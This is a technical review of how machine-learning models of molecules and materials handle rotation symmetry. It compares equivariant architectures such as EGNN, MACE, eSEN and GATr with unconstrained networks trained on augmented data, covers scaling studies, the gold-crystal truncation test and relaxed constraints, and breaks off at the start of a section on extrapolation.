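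E(RX) = E(X) and F(RX) = R F(X).

The second condition follows from the first, because the force is the negative gradient of the energy. Differentiating E(RX) = E(X) gives Rᵀ∇E(RX) = ∇E(X), and multiplying by R gives ∇E(RX) = R∇E(X). A network with an invariant energy therefore produces equivariant forces. Computing the gradient takes an extra backward pass, so some networks save time by predicting forces directly.

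Even if a network's predicted forces rotate correctly with the atoms, they may not conserve energy. Moving atoms around a closed loop should take no net work, which is guaranteed only when the network computes forces from the gradient of a predicted energy rather than predicting them directly. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, trained both versions of a network called eSEN on inorganic materials. Their average force errors were almost equal, at 43.6 millielectronvolts per ångström for the direct version and 44.0 for the gradient version. In simulations, however, the total energy drifted significantly with direct forces, while the gradient version conserved it.

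### Distances and angles

The simplest way to get an invariant energy is to give the network only quantities that rotation does not change. Distances between bonded atoms are not enough. A bent water molecule and a straight one can have the same two oxygen–hydrogen distances, so the network also needs the angle between the bonds. Hydrogen peroxide (H–O–O–H) can twist around its middle bond without changing any bond length or bond angle, so describing the twist requires a dihedral angle, which involves all four atoms.

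*GemNet* (Gasteiger, Becker and Günnemann, 2021) stores a list of numbers for each directed edge between nearby atoms. Each layer combines these lists with the distances, angles and dihedral angles to compute a new list for each edge. The outputs stay the same when the whole structure is rotated because none of the inputs change.

The lists belong to edges because an edge has a direction. If each atom stored only an invariant summary of its surroundings, the network would lose information about how one atom's surroundings are rotated relative to another's. Gasteiger and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the network, which stores a whole function on the sphere at each atom, can approximate any continuous invariant function. GemNet samples the function on the sphere only in the directions of neighbouring atoms, and the guarantee no longer holds for some ways of sampling.

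Invariant numbers can also produce forces directly, as weights on the arrows between atoms:

F_a = Σ_c f_ac (x_c − x_a).

Rotation turns the arrows but leaves the weights f_ac unchanged, so the weighted sum turns with the arrows. This form can express every rotation-equivariant force, provided the atoms do not all lie in one plane.

The extra computation comes from the groups of four atoms. If each atom has 30 neighbours, there are 30³ = 27,000 combinations per atom. *GemNet-OC* (2022) describes a version for larger systems that computes dihedral angles only around an atom's closest neighbours. With 8 closest neighbours, the count falls to 8 × 30² = 7,200. Such optimisations cut the overhead of the four-atom terms from 330 to 31 percent.

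### Vector features

Satorras, Hoogeboom and Welling (2021), in *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, introduced EGNN, which needs no angles. Each atom i enters a layer with a list of invariant numbers h_i and a position x_i, and leaves with new versions of both. The layer first computes a message for each pair of atoms:

m_ij = φ_e(h_i, h_j, ‖x_i − x_j‖²).

It then moves each atom along the lines that connect it to the others:

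x′_i = x_i + C Σ_{j≠i} (x_i − x_j) φ_x(m_ij).

C is one divided by the number of other atoms, and φ_x is a small network that outputs a single number. The new h_i depends on the old h_i and the sum of the messages, as in ordinary message passing.

To check equivariance, replace every x_i by Qx_i + g, where Q is a rotation or reflection and g is a shift. The shift cancels in each difference, which becomes Q(x_i − x_j). Its length stays the same, so the messages do too. The update becomes

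Qx_i + g + C Σ_{j≠i} Q(x_i − x_j) φ_x(m_ij) = Qx′_i + g,

which is the original result, rotated and shifted.

For example, put one atom at the origin and two others at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and let φ_x return the squared distance. The first atom moves to ½[(−1, 0, 0) + 4(0, −2, 0)] = (−0.5, −4, 0). A quarter-turn about the third axis puts the other atoms at (0, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). The first atom now moves to (4, −0.5, 0), which is its earlier position rotated by the same quarter-turn.

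The network needs about as much computation as an ordinary graph network, and the same equations work in any number of dimensions. Large systems need a limit on the number of neighbours per atom, because passing messages between all pairs of atoms would take too much computation.

### Spherical tensors

An arrow can represent a force but not every directional property. Spherical tensors generalize arrows to represent finer directional patterns. A tensor of angular order l has 2l + 1 components, and a rotation mixes these components only with one another.

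| Angular order | Components | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Energy |
| 1 | 3 | Force on an atom |
| 2 | 5 | How a molecule's response to an electric field varies with direction |
| 4 | 9 | The simplest directional pattern with the symmetry of a cube |

Spherical harmonics are functions that convert a direction into components of each order. To combine two tensors, a network uses the Clebsch–Gordan product. For example, two arrows a and b have nine products a_i b_j. One combination of these products is the dot product, which has order 0. Three other combinations form the cross product, which has order 1, and the remaining five form a tensor of order 2. When both arrows rotate together, each of these groups transforms separately. The Clebsch–Gordan coefficients are the fixed weights used in the combinations. In general, orders l₁ and l₂ combine into every order from |l₁ − l₂| to l₁ + l₂.

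MACE (Batatia, Kovács and colleagues, 2022) applies the Clebsch–Gordan product in two stages. To update an atom's tensors, a layer first combines each neighbour's tensors with the spherical harmonics of the neighbour's direction and a learned function of its distance, and sums the results. It then uses the product again to multiply this sum by itself, which gives the atom's new tensors. Every step preserves equivariance, and the final energy uses only the components of order 0.

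Adding before multiplying saves a lot of computation. The cube of a sum over 30 neighbours contains all 27,000 ordered triples, but the computer only has to add 30 terms and cube the result. The number of factors in the product is the correlation order ν. With ν = 3, a message depends on four atoms at once. On a flexible drug-like molecule, MACE's accuracy levelled off after two layers, while networks with ordinary pairwise messages needed up to five.

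Batatia and colleagues also varied ν and the angular order separately on aspirin. With invariant messages only, raising ν from 1 to 3 made the error fall faster as training data increased. At ν = 3, adding tensors of orders 1 and 2 lowered the error by a similar factor at every data size but hardly changed how fast it fell. Earlier work on a related network, NequIP, had found that equivariant features made the error fall faster. The aspirin result suggests that raising ν can provide much of that benefit, although it concerns a single molecule.

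eSEN uses a cheaper form of the product, from Passaro and Zitnick (2023), in *Reducing SO(3) Convolutions to SO(2) for Efficient Equivariant GNNs*. For each edge, the layer rotates the tensors so that the edge lies along a fixed axis. All but one of the edge's spherical-harmonic components of each order are then zero, so most of the multiplications disappear. The only freedom left is rotation about the edge, which is much simpler to handle. Afterwards the layer rotates the result back.

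The choice of nonlinearity also affects equivariance. Some earlier networks convert their tensors into values on a grid of directions, apply an ordinary nonlinearity and convert back. This can create patterns too fine for the grid, so equivariance is only approximate. eSEN instead multiplies each tensor by a function of invariant numbers. It also fades out messages as a neighbour approaches the cutoff distance of 6 ångströms. When Fu and colleagues removed the fading or capped the number of neighbours, test errors hardly changed, but simulations no longer conserved energy.

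### Geometric algebra

The networks above handle shifts by using differences between positions. *Geometric Algebra Transformer* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2023) presents GATr, a network that can represent absolute positions. Its inputs and outputs are multivectors, lists of 16 numbers that can describe a point, a line, a plane, a rotation or a shift.

Multivectors have a multiplication called the geometric product. A multivector u that represents a rotation or shift transforms any other multivector x into u x u⁻¹. The product is equivariant because the inner factors cancel:

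(u x u⁻¹)(u y u⁻¹) = u (xy) u⁻¹.

Requiring a linear map between two multivectors to be equivariant reduces its number of weights from 256 to nine. Each layer combines such maps with geometric products and a second operation, the join, which the network needs to compute the distance between two points. The objects then exchange information through attention, with attention weights computed from an inner product that does not change under rotations, reflections or shifts.

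This inner product is an ordinary dot product on 8 of the 16 components, so GATr can use the fast attention code written for standard transformers. The computation still grows with the square of the number of objects, but Brehmer and colleagues ran GATr on artery meshes with thousands of points. It beat the geometric and ordinary networks in their comparisons, which covered those meshes, simulations of interacting bodies and robot planning, but not molecules.

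### Frames and canonical orientations

An ordinary network can also become equivariant without special layers. Averaging its output over all rotations would work, but there are infinitely many. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, average over a small set of transformations F(X), called a frame, that depends on the input:

ψ(X) = mean of φ(g⁻¹X) over all g in F(X).

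The frame has to turn with the molecule, so that F(hX) = hF(X). The network φ then receives the same list of inputs for hX as for X, because (hg)⁻¹hX = g⁻¹X.

Puny and colleagues centre the molecule and align it with its principal axes, the directions in which its atoms are most and least spread out. Each of the three axes can point either way, so the aligned molecule has 2³ = 8 versions, or 4 if reflections are not allowed. They run an ordinary network once on each version. Canonicalisation uses a single standard orientation, so it needs only one run.

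Both methods can make a smooth network discontinuous. Suppose two carbon atoms lie at (±1, 0, 0) and two oxygen atoms at (0, ±1.001, 0). The longest axis runs through the oxygens. If the oxygens move inwards to ±0.999, the longest axis runs through the carbons, and the network receives the molecule turned by 90 degrees. An ordinary network isn't constrained to give both orientations the same energy, so the prediction can jump. The force has no meaningful value at a jump, which is a serious defect in a simulation.

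Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no rule for choosing a single orientation is continuous for three or more points in three dimensions, so a better rule for choosing the axes cannot remove the discontinuity. They also prove that no finite frame with equal weights preserves continuity in two dimensions, and conjecture the same for three. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) attributes the weak results of some canonicalisation methods to this discontinuity.

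Dym and colleagues repair frames by giving the orientations unequal weights that vary with the input, so that an orientation's weight shrinks to zero before the orientation drops out. In three dimensions, their construction needs up to n(n − 1) orientations for n atoms, or 380 for a molecule of 20 atoms, which is far more than 8.

### The cost of angular order

A network that keeps every order up to L stores (L + 1)² components per feature. A full Clebsch–Gordan product combines two such features into one, so its coefficient table has (L + 1)⁶ entries, many of them zero. The table has 729 entries for L = 2 and 117,649 for L = 6. Passaro and Zitnick align the features with the edge, which reduces the growth from order L⁶ to order L³.

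Most designers therefore truncate, discarding all orders above some L. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main layers of published networks rarely go beyond order 4. If the answer has a higher order, the network builds it from products of lower-order tensors. A product of ν tensors can reach order L × ν, which suggests that a network can reach any order by multiplying enough tensors.

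This reasoning fails when an atom's surroundings are symmetric. For example, an atom may have six identical neighbours at equal distances along the positive and negative x, y and z axes, forming the corners of an octahedron. The six arrows to the neighbours cancel, so the sum of order 1 is zero. One component of order 2 is proportional to 3z² − 1. It equals 2 for each of the two neighbours on the z axis and −1 for each of the other four, so its sum is also zero. The first nonzero directional sum has order 4. One of its components is proportional to x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ − 3/5, which is 2/5 for every neighbour. In a network truncated at order 3, every directional sum is zero, so multiplying these sums together cannot produce the missing tensor.

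Cen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are High-Degree Representations Really Unnecessary in Equivariant Graph Neural Networks?*, prove that if a rotation leaves a shape unchanged, it must also leave unchanged any tensor that an equivariant network computes for the whole shape. For a cube or an octahedron, only the zero tensor satisfies this at order 2 and at every odd order. EGNN's output vector for a whole cube is therefore zero however the cube is turned. Zero is the correct value, but it means the output cannot indicate the cube's orientation.

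Cen and colleagues propose HEGNN, which adds higher-order tensors to EGNN. It combines them through inner products, which require much less computation than Clebsch–Gordan products. HEGNN also improved on EGNN for interacting particles and small molecules without obvious symmetry.

Less symmetric shapes can cause a milder version of the problem. In a water molecule, the arrows from the oxygen atom to the two hydrogens add up to an arrow that bisects the bond angle. Rotating the molecule by 90 degrees about this summed arrow changes the molecule's plane but not the arrow, so products of the arrow cannot identify the plane. Abbott and colleagues note that further rounds of message passing can often supply the missing information from less symmetric neighbours, but not in some regular chains and honeycomb lattices.

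Truncation can still be a reasonable compromise for energies. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, express most current potentials in terms of one complete set of functions. Truncating that set in different ways gives models that differ by a factor of more than 100 in the computation they need, and those that need more are more accurate. Higher orders may matter more as training is scaled up, since Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that eSEN's error fell faster with added computing power when its maximum order was 4 rather than 2.

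### The gold test

In October 2026 Abbott and colleagues tested how truncation affects MACE on gold crystals. In a perfect gold crystal, each atom's surroundings have the symmetry of an octahedron. The atoms in the test crystals were slightly out of place, so the low-order sums were small instead of zero. The networks had to predict part of the electronic Hamiltonian, a table of numbers that describes the electrons around each atom. Its components have angular orders from 0 to 6.

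Abbott and colleagues fitted each network to a single structure of 64 atoms and tested it on 99 others. The results depended on the angular order of the component:

- Up to the truncation order L, MACE fitted the training structure and also predicted the new ones.
- Between L and L × ν, it fitted the training structure, but its predictions for the new ones were often no better than predicting zero.
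- Above L × ν, it could not fit even the training structure.

The middle case is the most misleading because the training error looks good. Products of very small tensors need very large coefficients to give the right answer, and these coefficients change steeply from one structure to the next.

Keeping every order up to 6 restored generalisation. The network still worked when Abbott and colleagues made it much smaller, so having more weights does not explain the improvement. The table gives the range of test errors over orders 1 to 6, where an error of 100 percent corresponds to predicting zero.

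| Features per order | Parameters | Test error, % | Time per atom, microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.13 million | 1.2–7.0 | 12.6 |
| 32 | 0.79 million | 2.1–7.2 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 0.34 million | 2.5–9.1 | 7.4 |

These times rely on specially optimised code. With the standard implementation, the smallest network took 41 microseconds per atom. A network of similar size without built-in rotation symmetry, the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), took 4.3 microseconds.

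The test is deliberately severe. Gold is unusually symmetric, the training set is a single structure, and Abbott and colleagues trained each network only once. They also rescaled the components to count equally, although those of order 6 are naturally about eight orders of magnitude smaller than those of order 0. The result is therefore strong evidence against truncating below the order of the target in near-symmetric materials, but it does not measure how much truncation reduces accuracy in ordinary energy predictions.

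## Building symmetry in or learning it from data

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021 to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, ended with a structure module that was equivariant to rotations. The developers of AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced this module with an ordinary network that starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step, and they trained it on randomly rotated copies of known structures. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite AlphaFold 3 as a notable example of a wider move from built-in equivariance to data augmentation. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 differ in many other ways, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of built-in symmetry.

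The change fits a more general argument that the computer scientist Richard Sutton made in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but that general methods work better in the long run because they take more advantage of growing computing power. According to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, the usual conclusion for symmetry is that a large enough model can learn it without help. Sutton's own examples are more mixed, since the vision networks he counts as successes kept convolution and some invariances.

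Built-in symmetry may also help at any scale. Training gradually narrows down a set of possible functions, and an equivariant network starts from a smaller set, so it may need fewer training steps even with unlimited data. The sample-complexity theorems cannot settle this because they concern the number of examples, not the amount of computation. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025) therefore studied it experimentally in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*

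### Two transformers and colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues simulated 400,000 scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. The objects' surfaces are made of triangles, on average 5,470 per scene. A network receives the positions of all the triangles at two successive time steps and predicts the positions of their corners at the next. The physics is symmetric under rotations, reflections and shifts, as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

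They compared a standard transformer with the geometric algebra transformer (GATr), which is similar but equivariant. Both networks treat the triangles as an unordered set and move each object as a rigid body, so even the standard transformer has some geometry built in.

The training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). For each budget, they tried several ways of dividing it between the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, where each token is one triangle. The test loss L fitted the formula

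L = A/N^α + B/D^β.

The budget C is proportional to N × D. If N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a), and the two terms fall as C^(−αa) and C^(−β(1−a)). In the best division, both fall at the same rate, so a = β/(α + β) and

L = F/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β).

The standard transformer had α = 0.909 and β = 0.379, which gives γ = 0.268 (95 percent confidence interval 0.213 to 0.284). GATr had α = 0.348 and β = 0.734, which gives γ = 0.236 (0.212 to 0.267). The intervals overlap, so the experiment provides no good evidence that one network improves faster than the other. But GATr's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every budget.

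With an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. However, this comparison uses nominal FLOP counts, and two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time. GATr performs many small operations that leave the processor partly idle, and a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the 13-fold advantage. Brehmer and colleagues think more efficient code could recover much of the lost speed.

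The two networks also differed in how best to use more computation. According to the fits, the best use of ten times the computation is about twice the parameters and five times the tokens for the standard transformer, but nearly five times the parameters and twice the tokens for GATr. One possible reason is that GATr's geometric product can represent free fall with very few parameters, while both networks need many to detect collisions precisely.

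In a second experiment, they fixed the training compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. Without augmentation, GATr's lead grew substantially as the data became scarcer. Augmentation made up for the lack of data, and the standard transformer did as well as GATr when it saw a small data set thousands of times with new shifts and rotations each time. When there was enough data for a single pass, augmentation made no difference and GATr kept its lead, so augmentation did not make up for limited computation.

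The study covers one task and two kinds of network. Its largest compute budget is about a millionth of the 10²⁵ FLOPs that Brehmer and colleagues give for the largest language models of the time. The fitted formula also predicts too low a loss for the largest equivariant models, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating GATr's curve.

### Four networks and 34 million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a larger benefit from symmetry when predicting the energies and forces of molecules. They trained four kinds of message-passing network on 34 million electrically neutral molecules, containing about 920 million atoms. In the main experiments, each network was trained on each molecule once. The simplest network receives the displacements between atoms as plain numbers and has no built-in rotation symmetry. The others are GemNet-OC, eSEN and a version of EGNN with several vectors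 per atom.

The table below lists the exponents from both studies, and its last column is calculated from them. The exponents are comparable only within a study because the tasks and losses differ.

| Study | Network | Built-in rotation symmetry | Exponent γ | Computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | Standard transformer | None | 0.268 | 13 times |
| Brehmer and colleagues | GATr | Multivectors | 0.236 | 19 times |
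| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | Unconstrained message passing | None | 0.142 | 132 times |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | eSEN | Tensors up to order 4 | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Since equivariant networks often use processors less efficiently, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time in GPU-hours on identical hardware. The loss again fell faster for networks with more symmetry built in, despite their slower tensor operations. The difference between the unconstrained network and eSEN persisted on a more varied set of 4 million structures, which included metal complexes, electrolytes and biomolecules.

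Data and parameters both contributed to the difference. When the amount of data, D, was the limit, the loss fell as D^(−0.31) for the unconstrained network and D^(−0.75) for eSEN. When the number of parameters, N, was the limit, it fell as N^(−0.28) and N^(−0.82), respectively. But in the study of colliding objects, the unconstrained network had the larger parameter exponent.

### A constant factor or a better exponent

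The two studies suggest different futures for built-in symmetry. If the losses of two networks fall with computation at the same exponent and one network always has half the loss, the other can match it with a fixed multiple of the computation, about 13 for an exponent of 0.268. A simpler network that trains 13 times as fast would then cancel the advantage at every computing budget.

Because the exponents differ, the multiple of eSEN's computation that the unconstrained network would need to match it grows with eSEN's budget. By the fitted curves, it would need about 490 times as much computation to match eSEN trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and about 33,000 times as much to match it at 10¹⁷. These figures extrapolate the unconstrained network's curve far beyond the budgets tested. If the curves did continue, no fixed speedup could make up the difference.

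Small differences in exponents also matter over large ranges of compute. In the central estimates for the two transformers, GATr's advantage falls from a factor of 2.3 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to 1.8 at 10¹⁹, and the curves would cross near 10²⁷. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the advantage could just as well stay constant or grow.

Existing theory does not explain the large differences between the molecular networks. A molecule of n atoms has 3n coordinates, and rotation symmetry removes only three dimensions. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore suggest that symmetry does more than reduce the dimension of the data.

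Some of the difference may also come from other features of the networks. GemNet-OC uses only invariant numbers, yet it improves faster than EGNN, which has equivariant vectors. Its messages depend on four atoms instead of two, and it connects atoms up to 10 ångströms apart instead of 6. The unconstrained network had a basic design and only 5 layers, because more layers made it worse, while EGNN and eSEN had 12. GATr and the standard transformer are more closely matched, so comparing them gives better evidence about symmetry itself. The molecular study is more useful for choosing among force-prediction networks, particularly because it measured training time.

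### Penalties, augmentation and averaging

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried three ways to make the unconstrained network more symmetric without changing its architecture, but none improved the exponent for computation.

The first was a symmetry loss, an extra training term that penalises wrong answers on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network used additional data slightly better, but training took six times as much computation. The exponent stayed the same, so the penalty only shifted the curve towards more computation. Just one kind of penalty was tested, and others might work better.

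Second, they tested augmentation by training the network for 100 passes over 1 percent of the data. The network eventually overfitted and stopped following a power law unless the data were randomly rotated. With random rotations, it followed the same law as in a single pass over the full data set, with an exponent of about 0.14, so rotated copies worked like fresh data, as in the experiment with colliding objects. The gap between the network and eSEN still grew with computation.

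The third was to average the trained network's predictions over several rotations of the input. The benefit was small and levelled off by about 32 rotations, so the unconstrained network must already have been close to equivariant. Most of its disadvantage compared with eSEN must have had another cause.

### How quickly networks learn rotation

Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how much of a network's loss comes from imperfect symmetry. They rotate a molecule at random, run the network and rotate the output back. An equivariant network gives the same result every time. For any other network, the squared error splits in the same way as in the orbit-averaging proof:

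total loss = loss of the average prediction + variance of the predictions over rotations.

The second term divided by the total is the share of the loss due to broken symmetry. In the example used for that proof, the share is 1/1.25, or 80 percent. For molecules, five to ten random rotations were enough for a stable estimate.

They applied this measure to three networks that learn rotation from data:

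- EScAIP predicts forces on atoms. The share fell to 0.1 percent within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, about a quarter of the way through the first pass over 950,000 examples.
- Proteína generates protein backbones by turning random noise into a structure. After a million steps, the share ranged from 0.04 percent on pure noise to about 6 percent on nearly finished structures.
- VoxMol removes noise from molecules stored as three-dimensional grids. Its share fell from 80 percent to about 2 percent within 10,000 steps, then rose to between 5 and 10 percent by 50,000 steps. The rise occurred because the other part of the loss kept shrinking while the symmetry part levelled off.

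The initial drop took a similar number of steps for large and small networks and for different amounts of data. Shen and colleagues explain it by the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Gradient descent is slow when the condition number, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest, is large. Early in training, the condition number for the symmetry part of the loss was about 1,000 times smaller than for the rest in EScAIP, 100 times smaller in Proteína and 10 times smaller in VoxMol, so rotation symmetry was easier to learn than the task itself.

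EScAIP is a weak test of learning symmetry from data alone, because all its internal features are invariant. Only the final layer breaks the symmetry, by using separate weights for the x, y and z components of the force. The network becomes exactly equivariant if training makes these three sets of weights equal. Proteína is a stronger test because it works directly on coordinates. VoxMol's training used only 90-degree rotations.

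Shen and colleagues describe the choice of architecture as a trade-off between the extra loss from imperfect symmetry and the lower efficiency of equivariant networks. Equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code is less optimised, and some are harder to train. If broken symmetry accounts for only 2 percent of the loss, an unconstrained network may reach a lower loss than an equivariant one in the same number of GPU-hours.

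But the 2 percent is the improvement from averaging a trained network's predictions. A network that was equivariant from the start might have learned quite different features and reached a much lower loss. In the molecular scaling study, for example, averaging hardly helped the unconstrained network, while eSEN did far better. So a small symmetry error does not show that building in symmetry would have brought only a small gain.

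### How symmetry develops inside a network

The Point-Edge Transformer (PET) is one of the most thoroughly studied networks without built-in rotation symmetry. For each atom, it takes the distances and vectors to nearby atoms as edges and uses attention to pass information between them. It learns rotation and reflection symmetry from augmented data.

In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) followed PET through 2,000 passes over a varied set of atomic structures and measured how much of each layer's output behaves like a tensor of each angular order. At random initialisation, almost all of the output had order 0. The force predictions stayed mostly order 0 for about the first 20 passes, then suddenly became mostly vectors (order 1). Part of the stress, a property with order-2 components, took about 200 passes to appear.

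After training, the median ratio of equivariance error to total prediction error was 10 percent for energies, 31 percent for forces and 26 percent for stresses. The final layer has to filter out a lot of unwanted angular components to reach these ratios. Domina and colleagues refitted only that layer with a penalty on asymmetry, which halved the equivariance error of the stress while increasing its prediction error by less than 1 percent. The gains for the other outputs were modest.

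PET has more trouble with some quantities, such as pseudoscalars, which are numbers that change sign in a mirror image, as a measure of left- or right-handedness does. The simplest one combines three arrows as a · (b × c). Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict a sum of such products for 1,000 distorted copies of one small molecule. It made no progress for about 120 passes. Then its pseudoscalar features suddenly grew and the error fell steeply.

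A component of the electron density with angular order 8 was harder still. PET learned nothing in 2,000 passes and ended up predicting zero. Adding spherical harmonics up to order 4 to its inputs solved the problem, but adding them only up to order 2 did not. A small amount of built-in geometry was therefore enough here, since these inputs give the network suitable functions to combine without forcing its output to be equivariant.

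Santos-Escriche and colleagues looked for the mechanisms in a much simpler transformer, with two layers of one attention head each. They trained it to classify sets of points in space, using a limited number of transformed copies. Shifts, rotations and changes of size were the easiest symmetries to learn, and combinations of them were harder. Transformations that change angles, such as shears, were the hardest, even with many more copies.

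For rotations, attention provides a convenient mechanism. The score between points x_i and x_j has the form x_iᵀBx_j, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to the dot product, which rotations leave unchanged:

(Rx_i)ᵀ(Rx_j) = x_iᵀRᵀRx_j = x_iᵀx_j.

B did not need to have exactly this form in the trained network, because attention depends only on differences between scores. The network's attention patterns barely changed when the input rotated.

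The network handled shifts by concentrating its attention on a single landmark point and subtracting that point's features from all the others. A shift moves every point by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. This subtraction requires a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Without a residual connection, a simplified network could not achieve both high accuracy and low invariance error. Layer normalisation, which rescales each point's features to a standard spread, helped the network handle changes of size.

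These mechanisms may explain why augmentation has worked well in chemistry, where shifts and rotations are the main symmetries of space, but they do not guarantee success on every task. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained a standard transformer to predict forces from raw atomic coordinates, its learning stalled almost immediately. The network also had no built-in bias toward nearby atoms, so the missing rotation symmetry may not have been the only problem.

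### PET compared with equivariant networks

Abbott and colleagues ran PET on the gold test that truncated MACE networks had failed. PET predicted all the components well, with similar errors for every angular order. The smallest version failed on the highest order at first, but succeeded once each kind of component had its own output layers. Unlike with MACE, the amount of computation PET needs does not depend on the angular order of the output.

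They also compared PET with published networks on larger data sets. The closest comparisons with equivariant networks concern two tasks.

A small PET network predicted the electric dipoles and polarizabilities of molecules faster and more accurately than MACE-MDP, an equivariant network built for these properties. The speed comparison gave PET an advantage, because Abbott and colleagues ran PET in single precision but MACE-MDP in double precision, as released, and without its accelerated code. PET, however, also ran without compilation. With both in double precision, a medium-sized PET network fitted twice as many atoms as MACE-MDP into the memory of one processor.

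For electron densities, the largest PET network matched the equivariant NequIP-L only after extra training with a loss that measured errors in the density itself. It surpassed NequIP-L when researchers also changed how they calculated the training targets. It took about a third as long per atom and fitted 14 times as many atoms into memory. Nobody has trained NequIP-L on the new targets, so the gain in accuracy may come from the targets as much as from the architecture, but the memory advantage does not depend on the targets.

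PET became more accurate and closer to equivariant as it grew from 2.8 million to 64.9 million parameters. Averaging N separately trained networks also reduced the equivariance error by a factor of roughly √N. Eight networks reduce it by a factor of about 2.8 but take almost eight times as long to train and run.

The remaining asymmetry matters more for some uses than others. Abbott and colleagues found that rotating the molecule made almost no difference to the total energy calculated from predicted densities. For the dipole, the variation between orientations reached about half of the model's total error in the most accurate cases. The order 3 and 4 components of the density were the least symmetric, and larger networks reduced their equivariance error only about as fast as their other errors.

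The worst predictions of infrared and Raman spectra, which show how a molecule absorbs or scatters light, mostly involved kinds of molecules that were rare in the training data. Averaging over orientations improved few of these predictions, so asymmetry was probably not the main cause of the failures. Equivariance error was also high for these molecules, so it could serve as a warning sign of poor predictions.

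### Relaxed constraints

A network can also have symmetry built in without enforcing it fully. A relaxed layer adds unconstrained terms to an equivariant one:

f(z) = β f_eq(z) + α₁f₁(z) + … + α_K f_K(z).

If every α is zero, the layer is equivariant. Researchers first allowed nonzero α for data with only approximate symmetry. More recently, they have done so when the symmetry is exact, because the equivariance constraints may make training harder by blocking some routes to a good solution. One 2024 method raises α from 0 to 1 during training and then returns it to 0, so the finished network is equivariant.

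The designer has to decide in advance how much freedom each layer should have. Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, let the training data determine this instead. For each layer, their method keeps a running average h of

r(z, y) − mean of r(g·z, g·y) over a few transformations g.

Here z is the layer's input, y is the correct final answer and r is a small learned function. If the transformed pairs are as likely as the original ones, the two parts have the same expected value, so h tends to zero. The values of α depend on h and go to zero with it, which leaves an equivariant layer. If some orientations are more common than others, h can settle at a nonzero value and the layer can keep some freedom to depart from equivariance.

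The transformations only have to generate the whole group. For rotations in space, a 90-degree turn about one axis and a 60-degree turn about another are enough. The proof assumes that the features and the learned function r converge by the end of training, which a decreasing learning rate encourages.

Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues tested the method on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes in 40 categories. The table gives the percentage of shapes that each network classified correctly. The shapes all have a standard orientation in the aligned version and are turned in the rotated version.

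| Network | Rotated shapes | Aligned shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant network | 68 | 68 |
| With an earlier form of relaxation (RPP) | 77 | 89 |
| With learned relaxation | 80 | 90 |

Relaxation helped most on the aligned shapes, where orientation carries useful information that a strictly symmetric network ignores. It also helped on rotated shapes, which supports the idea that strict constraints can hinder training. The learned method improved only slightly on the earlier one, so most of the gain came from relaxation itself. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues also report that their method outperformed earlier ones at generating the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules.

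### Which symmetries and tasks favour which approach

Nearly all the networks in this dispute have permutation symmetry built in. In the study of colliding objects, both transformers ignore the order of the triangles. PET and the four message-passing networks ignore the order of the atoms. This symmetry takes almost no effort to build in, because a transformer has it as soon as the designer leaves out the position labels.

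Shifts also take little computation to handle, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network did worse without shift invariance. The disagreement is therefore mainly about rotations and reflections, where exact symmetry can require computationally intensive tensor operations.

The choice also depends on the output. For a single invariant number, such as a molecule's energy, Shen and colleagues consider built-in symmetry relatively uncontroversial, because distances and angles are informative and quick to compute. The efficiency gap is larger when the output must rotate with the input, as forces and generated structures do. For these tasks, unconstrained networks are most attractive when there is plenty of data, or enough training time to show the network many rotated copies.

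Outputs of high angular order are difficult for both approaches, because exact tensors require a lot of computation and learned symmetry is least accurate there. A user who needs exact symmetry from PET can average its predictions over a carefully chosen grid of orientations, but the running time increases in proportion to the number of orientations.

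## Predictions outside the range of the training data

Symmetry supports predictions far from the training data, but only in certain directions. Suppose that a network f and the correct answer f* are both equivariant, and that the group acts on the outputs by linear maps that preserve length, such as rotations. Then

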